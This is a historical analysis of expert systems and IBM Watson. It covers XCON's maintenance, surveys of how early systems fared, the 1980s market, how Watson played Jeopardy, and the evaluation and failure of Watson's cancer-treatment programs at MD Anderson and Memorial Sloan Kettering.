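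Adding rules one at a time had been convenient early on, but it left the program disorganized. When Carnegie Mellon rewrote it in 1980, McDermott was surprised that the new version did more with only two-thirds as many rules. The developers had found places where one general rule could replace many narrow ones, and some easy tasks that the program did in needlessly difficult ways. The preference for more specific rules made maintenance even harder, because maintainers could not tell from reading a rule whether another would take precedence over it. Soloway and colleagues judged XCON's performance satisfactory but said the program was becoming harder to change. Digital therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing XCON's successor in it.

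Some of the telephone company AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, at 40–50% a year, and its programmers did not control the timing. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a program that configured AT&T's telephone switching and transmission equipment. A configurator was of little use if it could not handle a new product on the day it went on sale. The developers used few if-then rules and instead described each product in a formal language whose software flagged many contradictions automatically, which they found much easier to maintain. Before PROSE, staff took seven to fourteen days to get the specifications for one of these products to the factory, whereas the program could send a valid order at the push of a button. Any configurator would have had to keep up with the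 changing products, but the way the developers wrote down the knowledge affected how much work each change took.

### What became of the other systems

XCON was unusual among expert systems because few others were so large, and few companies had such an expensive problem that came up with every order. *Early Expert-Systems*, a survey by Gill (1995), gives a better idea of how ordinary systems fared. Gill started from a catalogue of commercial applications compiled in 1987, located an important subset by telephone, and gathered details of each. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

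Gill's analysis suggests that the short-lived systems had generally met their technical and economic targets. The most significant causes of their short lives were managerial. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep the people who had developed it, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the organization's priorities changed. Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995), in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, similarly recommended shaping users' expectations, choosing the domain experts more carefully, understanding how a system would affect people's jobs, and matching the development method to the business problem.

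Sometimes the need for an expert system disappeared. Bobrow and colleagues describe DARN, a prototype at Xerox for diagnosing faults in a computer's disk system, which was taking up between 30% and 50% of a repair group's resources. Outside events interrupted the work after three months. When the team returned three months later, Xerox had replaced the disk and its several controller boards with a new model that had a single, easily swapped board. The change made the knowledge base obsolete and left little for an expert system to do.

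It is hard to say whether a survival rate of about a third over five years is low without comparing it with the rate for ordinary business software of the same age, which also goes out of use. Still, *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes or seconds. Companies are more likely to publish their successes, and a published record does not show how long a system lasted, so the survey is better evidence that expert systems could work than of how often they did. The trade newsletter *Expert Systems Strategies* put the American total much higher. Its annual review, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), counted several hundred medium-sized to large systems and several thousand smaller ones, which did modest jobs such as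 running help desks and troubleshooting equipment.

British surveys had similar findings about the work these programs did. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the systems in operation were relatively simple in form and scope. A later survey of British organizations, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that they used the technology very little, and often only in routine roles. One country could have thousands of small systems even if most firms had none that mattered much to them.

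### How much brittleness explains

Brittleness was common to the whole expert-system approach, so it cannot by itself explain why some systems fell out of use while others, including XCON, lasted for years. Gill's findings also count against the simple version of the common explanation that expert systems failed because they were brittle.

XCON was brittle because it could fail on an unfamiliar order. Digital coped by employing a supervisor who could recognize a bad configuration and a group of programmers who could add the missing rule. This mostly took staff time, which XCON's large savings justified. A smaller system with the same weakness might save too little to justify even one full-time programmer. Once that programmer left, nobody would repair the rules, the advice would get worse, and users would stop consulting the system. A survey could reasonably record this as a failure to retain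 developers or to gain acceptance. Brittleness may therefore have contributed to some of the managerial causes Gill reported, although the survey does not show how many.

Gill's catalogue also listed commercial applications, so a program too brittle to leave the laboratory would not have appeared in it. Meeting the technical targets is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company usually sets them for the cases it has in mind, as the testers of PUFF and MYCIN did.

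Brittleness probably did most of its harm by limiting which tasks developers attempted. Bobrow and colleagues advised them to choose tasks that were "fairly routine and mundane, not exotic and rare", and to avoid any that depended on understanding English, complicated causes or human intentions. The surveys show that developers who followed this advice could build systems that worked, but it ruled out a large part of what experts do. Brittleness therefore did more to keep expert systems small and narrow than to kill them, and a market of such systems could not live up to the forecasts.

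### The $4 billion market

Some people in the field expected disappointment. INPUT (1985), a market research report, cited a remark by Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's calculating machines in the nineteenth century, that people tend first to overrate and then to undervalue such inventions. The report stated that expert systems would certainly go through the same cycle, but that it was unclear how far along they were. Drew McDermott of Yale University described a "deep unease" among experienced researchers during the commercial boom, in a 1984 conference panel published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985).

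One forecast had put the market at $4 billion. According to Gill, it turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller, which would make it around $400 million. Cutter Information Corp. estimated that American companies selling tools for building expert systems took in $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989, including their consulting work. This count is narrower than Gill's because it leaves out most of the hardware and the established software houses, which Cutter thought had earned at least another $20 million. Cutter called its method "less than scientific", and a rival firm's figures were about twice as high, but all of these estimates are far below $4 billion.

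One-year forecasts were also too high. The newsletter had predicted that vendors would sell 7,000 medium-sized tools and 400 mainframe tools in 1989, but it later estimated that they had sold about 4,500 and 237. The bestselling product, VP-Expert, cost $249 and had sold about 60,000 copies, many of them to schools.

The companies that suffered most sold specialized equipment. Early developers had favoured the programming language LISP and expensive workstations designed to run it, while corporate customers wanted programs that ran on the mainframes and personal computers they already owned. Phillips's Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), draws on more than twenty interviews to explain why so many of these firms failed. Many of the founders were academics with little management experience. Their firms confused selling products with selling consulting,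 offered tools that customers lacked the expertise to use, and raised expectations in the press that they could not meet. Meanwhile, ordinary computers were improving fast enough to make the specialized hardware a poor purchase. A company could make all these mistakes even if its customers' expert systems worked perfectly.

Vendors' income is a poor guide to how useful the systems were, because most of the benefit went to the companies that used them and did not appear in sales figures. If Digital's estimate is right, XCON alone saved $40 million a year, more than a third of what all the American tool vendors together earned in 1989. The label was also going out of fashion. The newsletter predicted that by the end of 1990 people would say "knowledge-based systems" instead of "expert systems", and people in the industry told Phillips that once a program succeeded, nobody called it artificial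 intelligence any more.

The same issue of the newsletter declared the end of the "AI winter", the slump in confidence and investment that had reduced the number of vendors in 1987 and 1988. It predicted that 1990 would be a good year and that 1991 and 1992 would be better still, as companies moved their systems onto mainframes where many people could use them at once. By 1992 most of the older systems in Gill's survey had gone out of use, and major companies were reducing or ending their commitment to the technology, though many others were still enthusiastic and building new systems.

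## Watson on Jeopardy: how it worked and what the win measured

Builders of expert systems had to write down what specialists knew, one rule at a time. That method stood little chance on *Jeopardy!*, whose clues range from cell biology to the characters in old novels. David Ferrucci's team at IBM sorted 20,000 past clues by the kind of answer each one required, such as a film, a planet or a senator. They found 2,500 kinds, and the most common made up less than 3% of the sample. The team therefore rejected large hand-built models as too slow, too narrow and too brittle (Ferrucci, 2010, *Building Watson*).

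The team spent almost four years on an alternative called DeepQA (QA stands for question answering). For each clue, the program searched a huge collection of ordinary text, proposed many possible answers and estimated how well the text supported each one. Watson had to store the text locally because, like the human players, it could not look things up on the internet.

Three players compete on Jeopardy. After the host reads a clue, the first to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the others try. An unsure player can stay silent and lose nothing. A few clues, called Daily Doubles, let one player bet on their answer. In the closing round, Final Jeopardy, everyone bets and must write an answer.

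### One clue, step by step

Ferrucci's slides use a $600 clue about cell division, in which mitosis splits a cell's nucleus and a second process splits the "liquid cushioning the nucleus." The answer is the name of that liquid, cytoplasm.

Watson first parsed the clue to find the words that stand for the answer, in this case "this liquid". The software for this step had about 6,000 rules, nearly as many as XCON had in 1987. The rules dealt with how people phrase clues, so Watson could use the same set for every subject.

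Next, the program ran many different searches and collected candidate answers, including organelle, vacuole, cytoplasm, plasma, mitochondria and blood. A typical clue produced hundreds. Most were bound to be wrong, but the program could not choose the right answer later if the searches had missed it.

The program then gathered evidence for each candidate and scored it in many ways. One test was whether the candidate was a liquid. Plasma scored 0.7, cytoplasm and vacuole 0.2, and organelle 0.1, so on this test alone Watson would have answered "plasma". But one passage described cytoplasm as a fluid surrounding the nucleus. The program had learned from text it had processed that a fluid is usually a liquid, which raised cytoplasm's score.

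Other scorers compared the wording of a passage with that of the clue. Kohn (2012), in *Clinical Decision Support*, showed why counting shared words is not enough. In another clue, Portugal celebrated in May 1898 the 400th anniversary of a certain explorer's arrival in India. A sentence about someone called Gary who arrived in India in May after celebrating an anniversary in Portugal contains most of the same keywords. To prefer Vasco da Gama to Gary, the program needed a scorer that could subtract 400 from 1898 and look for an arrival in 1498.

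Finally, Watson merged each candidate's scores into a single confidence, using weights from statistical models that the team had trained on past clues with known answers. The threshold for buzzing was near 50% for most of the game, so Watson would try to buzz if cytoplasm came out on top with a confidence of 80%, but would normally stay silent at 40%. The whole process would have taken a single processor core about two hours, so IBM spread it over 2,880 cores and got an answer in two to six seconds.

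Scoring the evidence made Watson much more accurate. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) reports that the system correctly answered 71.1% of 3,508 clues that neither the program nor its developers had seen. Removing all 50 evidence scorers lowered accuracy to 50.0%, but removing any one of them lowered it by less than a percentage point. Watson could therefore tolerate a weak component much better than a chain of rules can tolerate a missing rule. This redundancy might not help if the kind of question changed, because most of the scorers might then be wrong together.

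### Precision, coverage and the threshold

A player who attempts only the easiest clues will rarely be wrong but will usually lose. IBM's team therefore measured both the share of clues attempted and precision, the share of those attempts that were correct. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011) summarizes a 2011 lecture in which Ferrucci said that a typical winner got to answer 47% of the clues and was right on 90% of those. During Ken Jennings's record run of 74 wins, the figures were 62% and 92%. The IBM system that the team started with in 2007 had reached a precision of only 14%. By late 2010, after eight versions, Watson was consistently playing within the range of past winners.

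Players attempt more clues than they get to answer, because somebody else often buzzes first. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, estimated how often people tried, using records of about 3,000 episodes. Multiplying their attempt rates by precision gives a rough minimum for the share of all clues each group could answer:

| Player | Clues attempted | Precision | Share of all clues answered correctly |
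|---|---|---|---|
| Average contestants | 61% | 87% | 53% |
| 100 best players | 80% | 89% | 71% |
| Ten best players | 85.5% | 91.5% | 78% |
| Watson, made to answer everything | 100% | 71.1% | 71% |

The comparison is loose because the human and machine figures come from different clues. It suggests that Watson could answer about as many clues as a very strong player, but probably fewer than the ten best players. Its precision looks poor only because it had to answer every clue in the test.

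A made-up example shows how skipping clues can affect the score. Suppose Watson faces 100 clues and its confidence is accurate: it is 95% sure on 40 of them, 80% on 20, 60% on 20, 30% on 10 and 20% on the last 10. If it answered them all, it would get 71 right. The last two columns below give its score when a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses either one point, as on *Jeopardy!*, or nine.

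| Threshold | Clues attempted | Right | Precision | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 71 | 71% | 42 | −190 |
| 50% | 80 | 66 | 82.5% | 52 | −60 |
| 70% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 48 | 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 38 | 95% | 36 | 20 |

Raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 90% lifts precision from 82.5% to 95%, but halves the number of clues attempted. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *c* points, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1 and 90% when *c* is 9.

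Larger penalties for mistakes also make accurate confidence more important. Suppose Watson is right on only 85% of the clues to which it assigns 95% confidence. With a threshold of 90%, it would get 34 right and 6 wrong. It would still earn 28 points under the quiz's rules, but it would lose 20 points if the penalty for each mistake were nine.

A player who stays silent gives the others a better chance to score, so buzzing can be worthwhile even when the player is slightly less than 50% likely to be right. Tesauro and colleagues derived a confidence threshold of *G*/(2*G* − *N*), where *G* is the gain in the chance of winning the game from a right answer and *N* is the change from staying silent, which is negative. For a $1,000 clue early in a game between people, they estimated *G* at 3.25 percentage points and *N* at about −0.96, which gives a threshold of 44%. Former contestants who played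 practice games against Watson were surprised that it would buzz at 50% confidence, and some objected strongly.

Near the end of a game, the best confidence threshold for answering could vary widely. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000, its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, and one $800 clue remained before the final round. The best threshold was zero, because a right answer would have made Watson's win certain and a wrong one would have left it no worse off than not answering. The threshold was set to win the game, even when that meant guessing with almost no idea of the answer.

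### The match

Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on January 14, 2011, according to Ferrucci (2013), and the show aired a month later. Over two games Watson scored $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Rutter $21,600, so Watson won by $53,147. Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* describes an informal poll in which half of 26 staff members had picked Watson to win, but none had expected a margin above $25,000.

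Much of Watson's large margin came from its speed on the buzzer. On the second day of broadcasts, Watson buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011). Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two players as strong as its opponents all tried to buzz, Watson would win the buzz about 70% of the time, compared with a third if all three were equally fast.

Watson's win also owed something to strategy. Watson calculated where the Daily Doubles were likely to be hidden and how much to bet on them. In simulated matches against players like Jennings and Rutter, it won 71% of the time when it hunted for Daily Doubles and 62% when it picked clues from left to right and top to bottom. IBM's team estimated that all its strategic methods together raised Watson's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. These methods didn't improve Watson's answers, except that its choice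 of clues could give it some practice in a category.

Watson's practice games are better evidence of its reliability than the one televised match. Watson won 47 of 73 games against ordinary former contestants. An improved version then won 39 of 55 against players who had reached the semi-finals or finals of the show's annual Tournament of Champions. Three equal players would each win a third of the games, so Watson was clearly better than its opponents. But it lost 16 of those 55 games, so a loss on television would not have been very surprising. A loss would have made Watson harder for IBM to sell without changing its ability to answer questions.

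### Toronto

Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game. The Final Jeopardy category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. Jennings and Rutter both answered Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????"

Watson had no rule that the answer must fit the category. Ferrucci explained that the team had tried such rules and found they made results worse. After Watson repeatedly failed to name a month in the category "Months of the Year", the developers added a filter that allowed only the twelve months. Watson then missed a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar, Ramadan. DeepQA avoided such failures by treating the category as evidence that other evidence could outweigh, but this occasionally led to an answer that no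 human contestant would have considered.

Watson's confidence in Toronto was only 14%, against 11% for Chicago and 10% for Omaha. On an ordinary clue it would not have buzzed, but Final Jeopardy requires an answer. The error exposes a weakness in how Watson understood the clue, but one answer cannot show whether its confidence was well calibrated, meaning that answers rated at 14% are right about 14% of the time. Tesauro and colleagues, who had far more answers to go on, reported that Watson tended to be slightly overconfident when its confidence was around 50%, which was usually the threshold for buzzing.

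A low confidence estimate is useful only if something depends on it. Players place their Final Jeopardy bets after seeing only the category, so Watson used a separate model to predict its accuracy from the category's title. That model usually predicted poor results on certain subjects, including "US Cities", and Watson bet just $947 of its $36,681. Its large lead may also have favoured a small bet, but a good warning system should produce this outcome, in which a ridiculous answer does almost no damage.

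A less famous mistake from the same game is more worrying. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*, one clue called for a period of art, and Watson responded as if the clue called for an artist. The right answer was on its list with a low probability. Watson did not have to answer, so its confidence in the wrong kind of answer had presumably cleared the threshold, and a user who relied on the confidence score would have had no warning.

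### From the quiz to the clinic

IBM turned almost immediately to medicine, where the right answer is often less clear than on Jeopardy. Every clue on the show had one short correct answer, which the writers had settled in advance. Doctors often disagree about treatment, as the judges of MYCIN's prescriptions did, so a system trained to match one group's choices would not necessarily satisfy another.

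The show had been running for 27 years, and its old clues came with official answers. The team could train Watson on some and test it on thousands more that nobody had looked at. To produce its confidence scores, Watson's models learned from past clues how much to trust each kind of evidence, but the weights learned from trivia might not suit a patient's records. Watson also received the right answer to each clue during play, when the host revealed it, and its accuracy rose by about four percentage points from the first clue in a category to the last. A doctor, by contrast, may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and will never see what a different one would have done.

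Watson could skip a hard clue, and it lost only points for a wrong answer. A medical program can also decline to give advice, but the patient still needs treatment, and the doctor must handle the hardest cases alone. Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions to Making Medical Diagnoses* (2011) explained that 80% confidence was enough to risk money on the show but left a one-in-five chance that a patient had something else. IBM therefore planned for the medical version to list several possible diagnoses, each with a probability. This is sensible because a doctor can order a test to choose between them. However, as with MYCIN, the doctor would have to notice if the right answer was missing.

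IBM's first medical test of Watson used quiz questions similar to those on *Jeopardy!*. Ferrucci's team ran the unmodified *Jeopardy!* system on 188 diagnosis questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a competition run by the American College of Physicians. The developers had not seen these questions, one of which simply asked for the skin rash associated with Lyme disease. A presentation published by NIST, the American standards agency, mentions a collection of 5,000 questions from the same competition. One of these lists joint pain, abdominal pain, a raised purple rash and signs of kidney inflammation, and the answer is Henoch-Schönlein purpura, an inflammation of small blood vessels.

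In *Watson*, Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues (2013) then described how to adapt the system to medicine and improve its performance there, to support doctors' decisions with evidence. Doctor's Dilemma was a reasonable place to start because it tested whether a system built for general knowledge could handle medical language. But the test used only 188 questions, so a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The *Jeopardy!* team had used thousands of clues to detect changes of half a point.

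A higher score on such questions would also not solve most of the difficulties a program would face in a clinic. Whoever wrote the question about the purple rash had already picked out the four findings that mattered, just as someone had summarized the cases for MYCIN's evaluation. The NIST presentation describes the problems a program would find in real hospital records. Doctors copy and paste from earlier notes, so the same information appears repeatedly. They misspell words and abbreviate inconsistently. Any doctor can add to a patient's problem list, but few delete problems that have passed, and the lists often contradict themselves.

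In his slides, Ferrucci proposed moving next from specific questions to entire medical records, and from a single answer to a dialogue in which the program would ask for missing information and show its evidence. IBM's researchers were still working on part of this six years after the match. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) described a system that broke a patient summary into separate pieces of information and reasoned from them to a diagnosis or treatment, but somebody had to write the summary first. By 2017, IBM and its hospital partners had spent years trying to make Watson useful to cancer doctors.

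## The Oncology Expert Advisor at MD Anderson

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, was one of IBM's first medical partners. Between 2012 and 2016 the hospital spent $62.1 million on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a program built on Watson's technology that never went into routine clinical use. IBM also developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it around the world. IBM described the two efforts as separate, according to STAT's 2017 investigation, which Scientific American published as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The failure in Houston is therefore weak evidence about the quality of Watson for Oncology's advice.

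### What the program was for

MYCIN had relied on doctors to type in the facts of a case, but the Oncology Expert Advisor was supposed to find them in the patient's records, including doctors' free-text notes. *MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor Powered by IBM Watson* (2014), a conference abstract by the project's team, describes the intended design. The program would summarize the patient's history chronologically, then weigh that summary against treatment guidelines, published research and the hospital's own expertise, suggest treatments, and match the patient to clinical trials. It would also warn of harmful side effects and help researchers find groups of similar patients.

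In Houston, the program had to assemble the question from years of notes before it could look for an answer. DeepQA had not needed this step on *Jeopardy!*, where every clue was complete in a sentence or two.

The tool was meant mainly for doctors outside the hospital. According to CIO, a magazine for technology managers, it was intended to help community oncologists provide the same level of care as MD Anderson's specialists. In its announcement, MD Anderson (2013) promised its network of clinicians access by computer and mobile device. Lynda Chin, the professor of genomic medicine who led the project, emphasized matching patients to clinical trials, because existing treatments would not be enough for many of them. The Texas Tribune (2013) reported that the team had loaded 25,000 leukemia cases into the program before a public demonstration that October, where it made recommendations for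 individual patients. The doctor presenting it said that clinicians would still make the final decision.

### From one blood disease to lung cancer

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012, for $2.4 million. The program was to advise on lower-risk myelodysplastic syndrome, or MDS, a disorder in which the bone marrow makes too few healthy blood cells. Builders of expert systems had learned to choose narrow tasks like this one.

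The contract made it hard to limit the program to MDS. In *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, an essay on the project's failure, Dinsmore quotes a clause under which MD Anderson would pay IBM about a third of the value it derived from a working system, with a minimum of $450,000 a month, or $5.4 million a year. Dinsmore says the hospital treated only about 300 MDS patients a year, so the minimum fee would have been about $18,000 per patient. The program would have needed to cover more cancers or reach more hospitals to be worth running.

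According to CIO, the project team added five more types of leukemia after eight months, and lung cancer two years after that. Adding a cancer means redoing much of the work, because the drugs, relevant tests and trials are different. MD Anderson and IBM extended their contract 12 times. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, an IBM manager later said the focus had changed because the project was in an "evaluation phase".

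The team tried the leukemia and lung cancer versions at the hospital, using records from its old system, ClinicStation. In 2016 MD Anderson replaced ClinicStation with Epic, a widely used commercial system, and nobody updated the program to work with it. The planned pilots at other hospitals never took place. IBM ended its support on September 1, 2016. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the agreement then in force, which described the system as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and prohibited doctors from treating patients with it, except as needed for testing. The hospital then invited new bids for the work, and IBM was free to submit one.

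### The audit

The UT System Audit Office completed a "Procurement Special Review" of MD Anderson on January 31, 2017. The auditors found that the hospital had paid outside firms $62.1 million by the end of August 2016. According to CIO, almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, while Becker's Hospital Review puts PwC's share at $23 million. PwC's work included a business plan for the program.

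MD Anderson awarded six of the seven service agreements without competitive bidding, according to Fierce Biotech, and the fees were "consistently set just below" the amount that would have required the board's approval. CIO reports that six uncompetitive purchases were worth $51.4 million, more than four-fifths of the total, and that two lacked the formal justification the rules required. The project also bypassed the hospital's information technology department. According to the audit, as reported in ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project*, Chin did not consider it an IT project, so the usual rules for developing software were not applied. Some payments drew on donations the hospital had not yet received, as Engadget (2017) noted.

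The most important finding for judging the technology is that MD Anderson paid its contractors whether or not they completed the work originally agreed. Digital, by contrast, had held XCON's developers to a deadline and an accuracy target. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, accepted the finding but replied that goals naturally shift in research. He added that the documents were too incomplete to determine whether the contractors had met the revised milestones.

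The auditors examined contracts and purchasing, and warned readers not to treat their results as a judgement on the program's "scientific basis or functional capabilities", which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. The audit is therefore strong evidence of bad management, but it cannot show that good management would have produced a useful tool.

### What the accuracy figures measured

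The earliest results are in the 2014 abstract. The team trained the program on 400 past cases and tested its standard treatment recommendations on 200 leukemia cases, counting an answer as correct if it matched what MD Anderson's doctors had decided. Accuracy was 82.6%. The program gave a wrong answer with high confidence 2.9% of the time and a correct answer with low confidence 0.4% of the time.

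These percentages can't be shares of the 200 cases, because 0.4% of 200 is less than one. They are probably shares of individual suggestions, several of which could concern the same patient. If all three are percentages of the same total, 17.4% of the suggestions were wrong, and only about a sixth of those came with high confidence. That would have been useful, since a doctor could have treated low confidence as a warning. But, as with Watson's threshold for buzzing, a stricter definition of high confidence would have reduced the number of confident errors without improving any of the recommendations.

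IBM's better-known figure is 90% accuracy for lung cancer. In 2017 the company attributed it to the audit, but according to Becker's Hospital Review, the auditors got it from interviews with hospital staff. The auditors said in their report that they were giving no opinion on how well the system worked. The figure may be right, but without the number of patients and a definition of agreement, nobody can tell whether it was an improvement on the 82.6% for leukemia. IBM told BioWorld that year that it was working with MD Anderson to publish the pilot's results.

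The most detailed evidence appeared in 2019, when Simon and colleagues published *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care* in The Oncologist. They had established correct answers for about 1,000 past patients and tested the program's steps separately. Besides precision, they measured recall, the share of the right answers that the program found. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high.

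| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts that don't depend on time, such as the diagnosis | – | – | 90–96% |
| Extracting facts that do, such as the timeline of past treatment | – | – | 63–65% |
| Suggesting approved treatments | 88% | 99.9% | 93.6% (calculated) |
| Finding suitable clinical trials | 96.9% | 97.9% | 97.4% (calculated) |

The program almost never missed a suitable treatment, and about one in eight of its suggestions was wrong. That is a reasonable balance for a doctor choosing from a list. The figures for clinical trials were even better.

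The program was weakest on the timeline, with an F1 score of 64%. If precision and recall were equal, it would have missed 36 of every 100 dated facts in the records, and 36 of every 100 it reported would have been wrong. Such errors add up when a decision depends on several facts. As a rough guide, if each fact's chance of being right equals its F1 score and the errors are independent, the program would get three diagnosis facts all right about 80% of the time (0.93³), but three dated facts only about 26% of the time (0.64³).

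A system that reads timelines this badly can still suggest treatments well if most treatment choices don't depend on the timeline. A patient's first treatment depends largely on the type and stage of the cancer. After a relapse, the doctor also needs to know which drugs the patient has already had, in what order, and how soon the disease returned. Specialists disagree most about relapsed patients, and community doctors might most want advice on them. An average over all patients could hide poor performance on this group.

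Two doctors at MD Anderson had praised the program's histories in a 2015 Washington Post article, and one of them, Koichi Takahashi, said of Watson, "He beats me." A summary that gathers years of notes in seconds would impress a busy doctor, even if some of its dates were wrong. The doctor would have to go back to the notes to find those errors, which is the work the program was meant to save.

Like the tests of MYCIN and PUFF, all these evaluations stayed close to the intended conditions. The leukemia recommendations were compared with the decisions of the hospital whose expertise the program was supposed to reproduce. Simon and colleagues used only past records, so their results could not show whether doctors would choose better treatments with the program's help. They fairly described their findings as a demonstration of technical feasibility. It remained unknown how well the program would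 read notes from other hospitals, with different abbreviations and habits, although it was meant to be most useful there.

### Why the project ended

One explanation is that the technology could not process clinical records reliably. Chin told STAT that "teaching a machine to read a record is a lot harder than anyone thought", and that her team had spent countless hours on acronyms, shorthand, mistakes and differences in writing style. Advisory Board (2021), summarizing a New York Times report, mentions trouble reading the new records system. It also quotes the business professor Shane Greenstein, who said MD Anderson had attempted "real-time cancer diagnosis, with an immature technology". The program actually advised on treatment after diagnosis, but his point about immaturity still applies.

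The timeline scores support this reading. Simon and colleagues had every reason to present their program well, and they still reported only 63–65%. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Research unlocks insights into lung cancer evolution from electronic medical records* describes a different program that was also weak on timing. Tested on 1,028 documents from 120 lung cancer patients, it scored 79.7% at extracting facts about how tumours had changed and 62.0% at placing them in time. The timing scores are so close partly by chance, since the records and definitions were different. But the shared difficulty suggests that better purchasing rules in Houston would not have solved the problem.

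Chin considered a shortage of data an even bigger obstacle. She argued that even 10,000 lung cancer patients would be too few to discover which subgroups respond to which treatment. Dividing them by four yes-or-no characteristics and three treatments would leave an average of about 200 in each group. The shortage explains why the program could not discover better treatments, but not why it failed to pass on what MD Anderson's specialists already knew.

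Dinsmore blames poor leadership instead. He points out that everyone in healthcare knows records are messy, and that the team must have known how hard they were to read when, about eighteen months into the work, it asked for $14 million to cover five more leukemias. He thinks a team facing an insurmountable problem would not have asked to expand. But teams often underestimate the remaining work, as McDermott did with XCON, and this team's funding did not depend on results. If CIO is right that the expansion came after only eight months, the team also had less time to discover how hard the records were to read.

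Dinsmore's argument about other hospitals is stronger. Chin told the auditors that the outside pilots had not happened because of "a lack of engagement or interest" among partners and the time needed for compliance and security reviews. Dinsmore notes that IBM left about 30 months after this phase was approved, which is a long time for a security review. He suspects that the partners did not want to upload their patients' records to IBM's cloud. Asking hospitals what they would accept before spending the money would have cost little, and it was a manager's job.

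Either side can also cite the move to Epic as evidence. A hospital plans such a change well in advance, so a well-run project would have budgeted for it. But a tool that needs substantial repair whenever a hospital changes its software would be expensive to install anywhere else. CIO wrote that Watson "never learned to read the new record format", but the auditors recorded only that the program had not been updated, and nobody appears to have tested it on the new records.

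IBM maintained that the project was a success and could probably have been deployed if MD Anderson had wanted to continue. This is hard to reconcile with an agreement that described the system as not ready for clinical use, unless "success" meant a research prototype that performed well in tests, which can still need years of work.

The published evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. The program had a serious weakness in reading patient histories, and bad management allowed the project to grow from one disease to many before anyone had fixed that weakness or confirmed that other hospitals wanted the tool. It is less clear which problem would have stopped the project on its own.

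A fairly simple experiment could have helped settle this. The team could have run the program twice on the same new patients, once with the history it had extracted and once with a history that a doctor had corrected. Much better advice with the corrected histories would have meant that reading the records was the main technical problem. Repeating the test at a hospital that used Epic would have shown how much the change of system mattered. Timeline scores from each year of the project would also help, because steady improvement until the money stopped would point to management, and several years without progress would point to the technology. The partner hospitals' reasons for staying out would help too, especially if some had seen the program work and still declined.

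## Watson for Oncology: training, agreement studies and withdrawal

Watson for Oncology, IBM's other cancer program, spread much further than the one in Houston. It recommended treatments for patients already diagnosed with cancer, and by 2018 IBM said 230 hospitals around the world were using it. Memorial Sloan Kettering agreed in 2012 to train it. In February 2013 IBM announced a commercial application for lung cancer and said Watson's performance had improved by 240% since *Jeopardy!* (Fitzgerald, 2013, *Watson's medical expertise offered commercially*). The figure presumably referred to speed, since Watson had already answered about 71% of quiz clues correctly and couldn't have become 240% more accurate. IBM began selling Watson for Oncology in Asia a few years later.

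### How Sloan Kettering trained the program

In 2017, STAT reporters watched three of the hospital's specialists teach the program about bladder cancer while five IBM engineers sat across the table. According to Scientific American, the doctors went through one clinical situation after another and marked each possible treatment green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). Strong evidence supported some choices, but the doctors had to pick a colour even without it. For patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, the surgeon thought removing the bladder seldom helped, and the radiation specialist pointed out that not every decision had a randomized trial to support it.

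A hospital that bought the program entered a new patient's details, and Watson sorted the treatments into the same three groups. For stomach cancer, the details included the stage, the patient's age and weight, and any earlier treatment (Park and Chae, 2023, *The Fidelity of Artificial Intelligence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*). Based on the appendix to one study, the health-informatics researcher Enrico Coiera suspected that the core of the program was a statistical classifier, which learns to associate patterns of characteristics with treatments (Coiera, 2018, *Journal Review*).

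Watson also searched medical journals, but only for articles to display beside recommendations that came from its training. The articles could therefore be a poor match for the patient. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, normally used drugs called taxanes only if a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Watson sometimes recommended one for a patient whose cancer had not spread there, and cited a study of patients whose cancer had. Unlike MYCIN, which could display the rule it was using, Watson could not explain why it had chosen a treatment for a particular patient.

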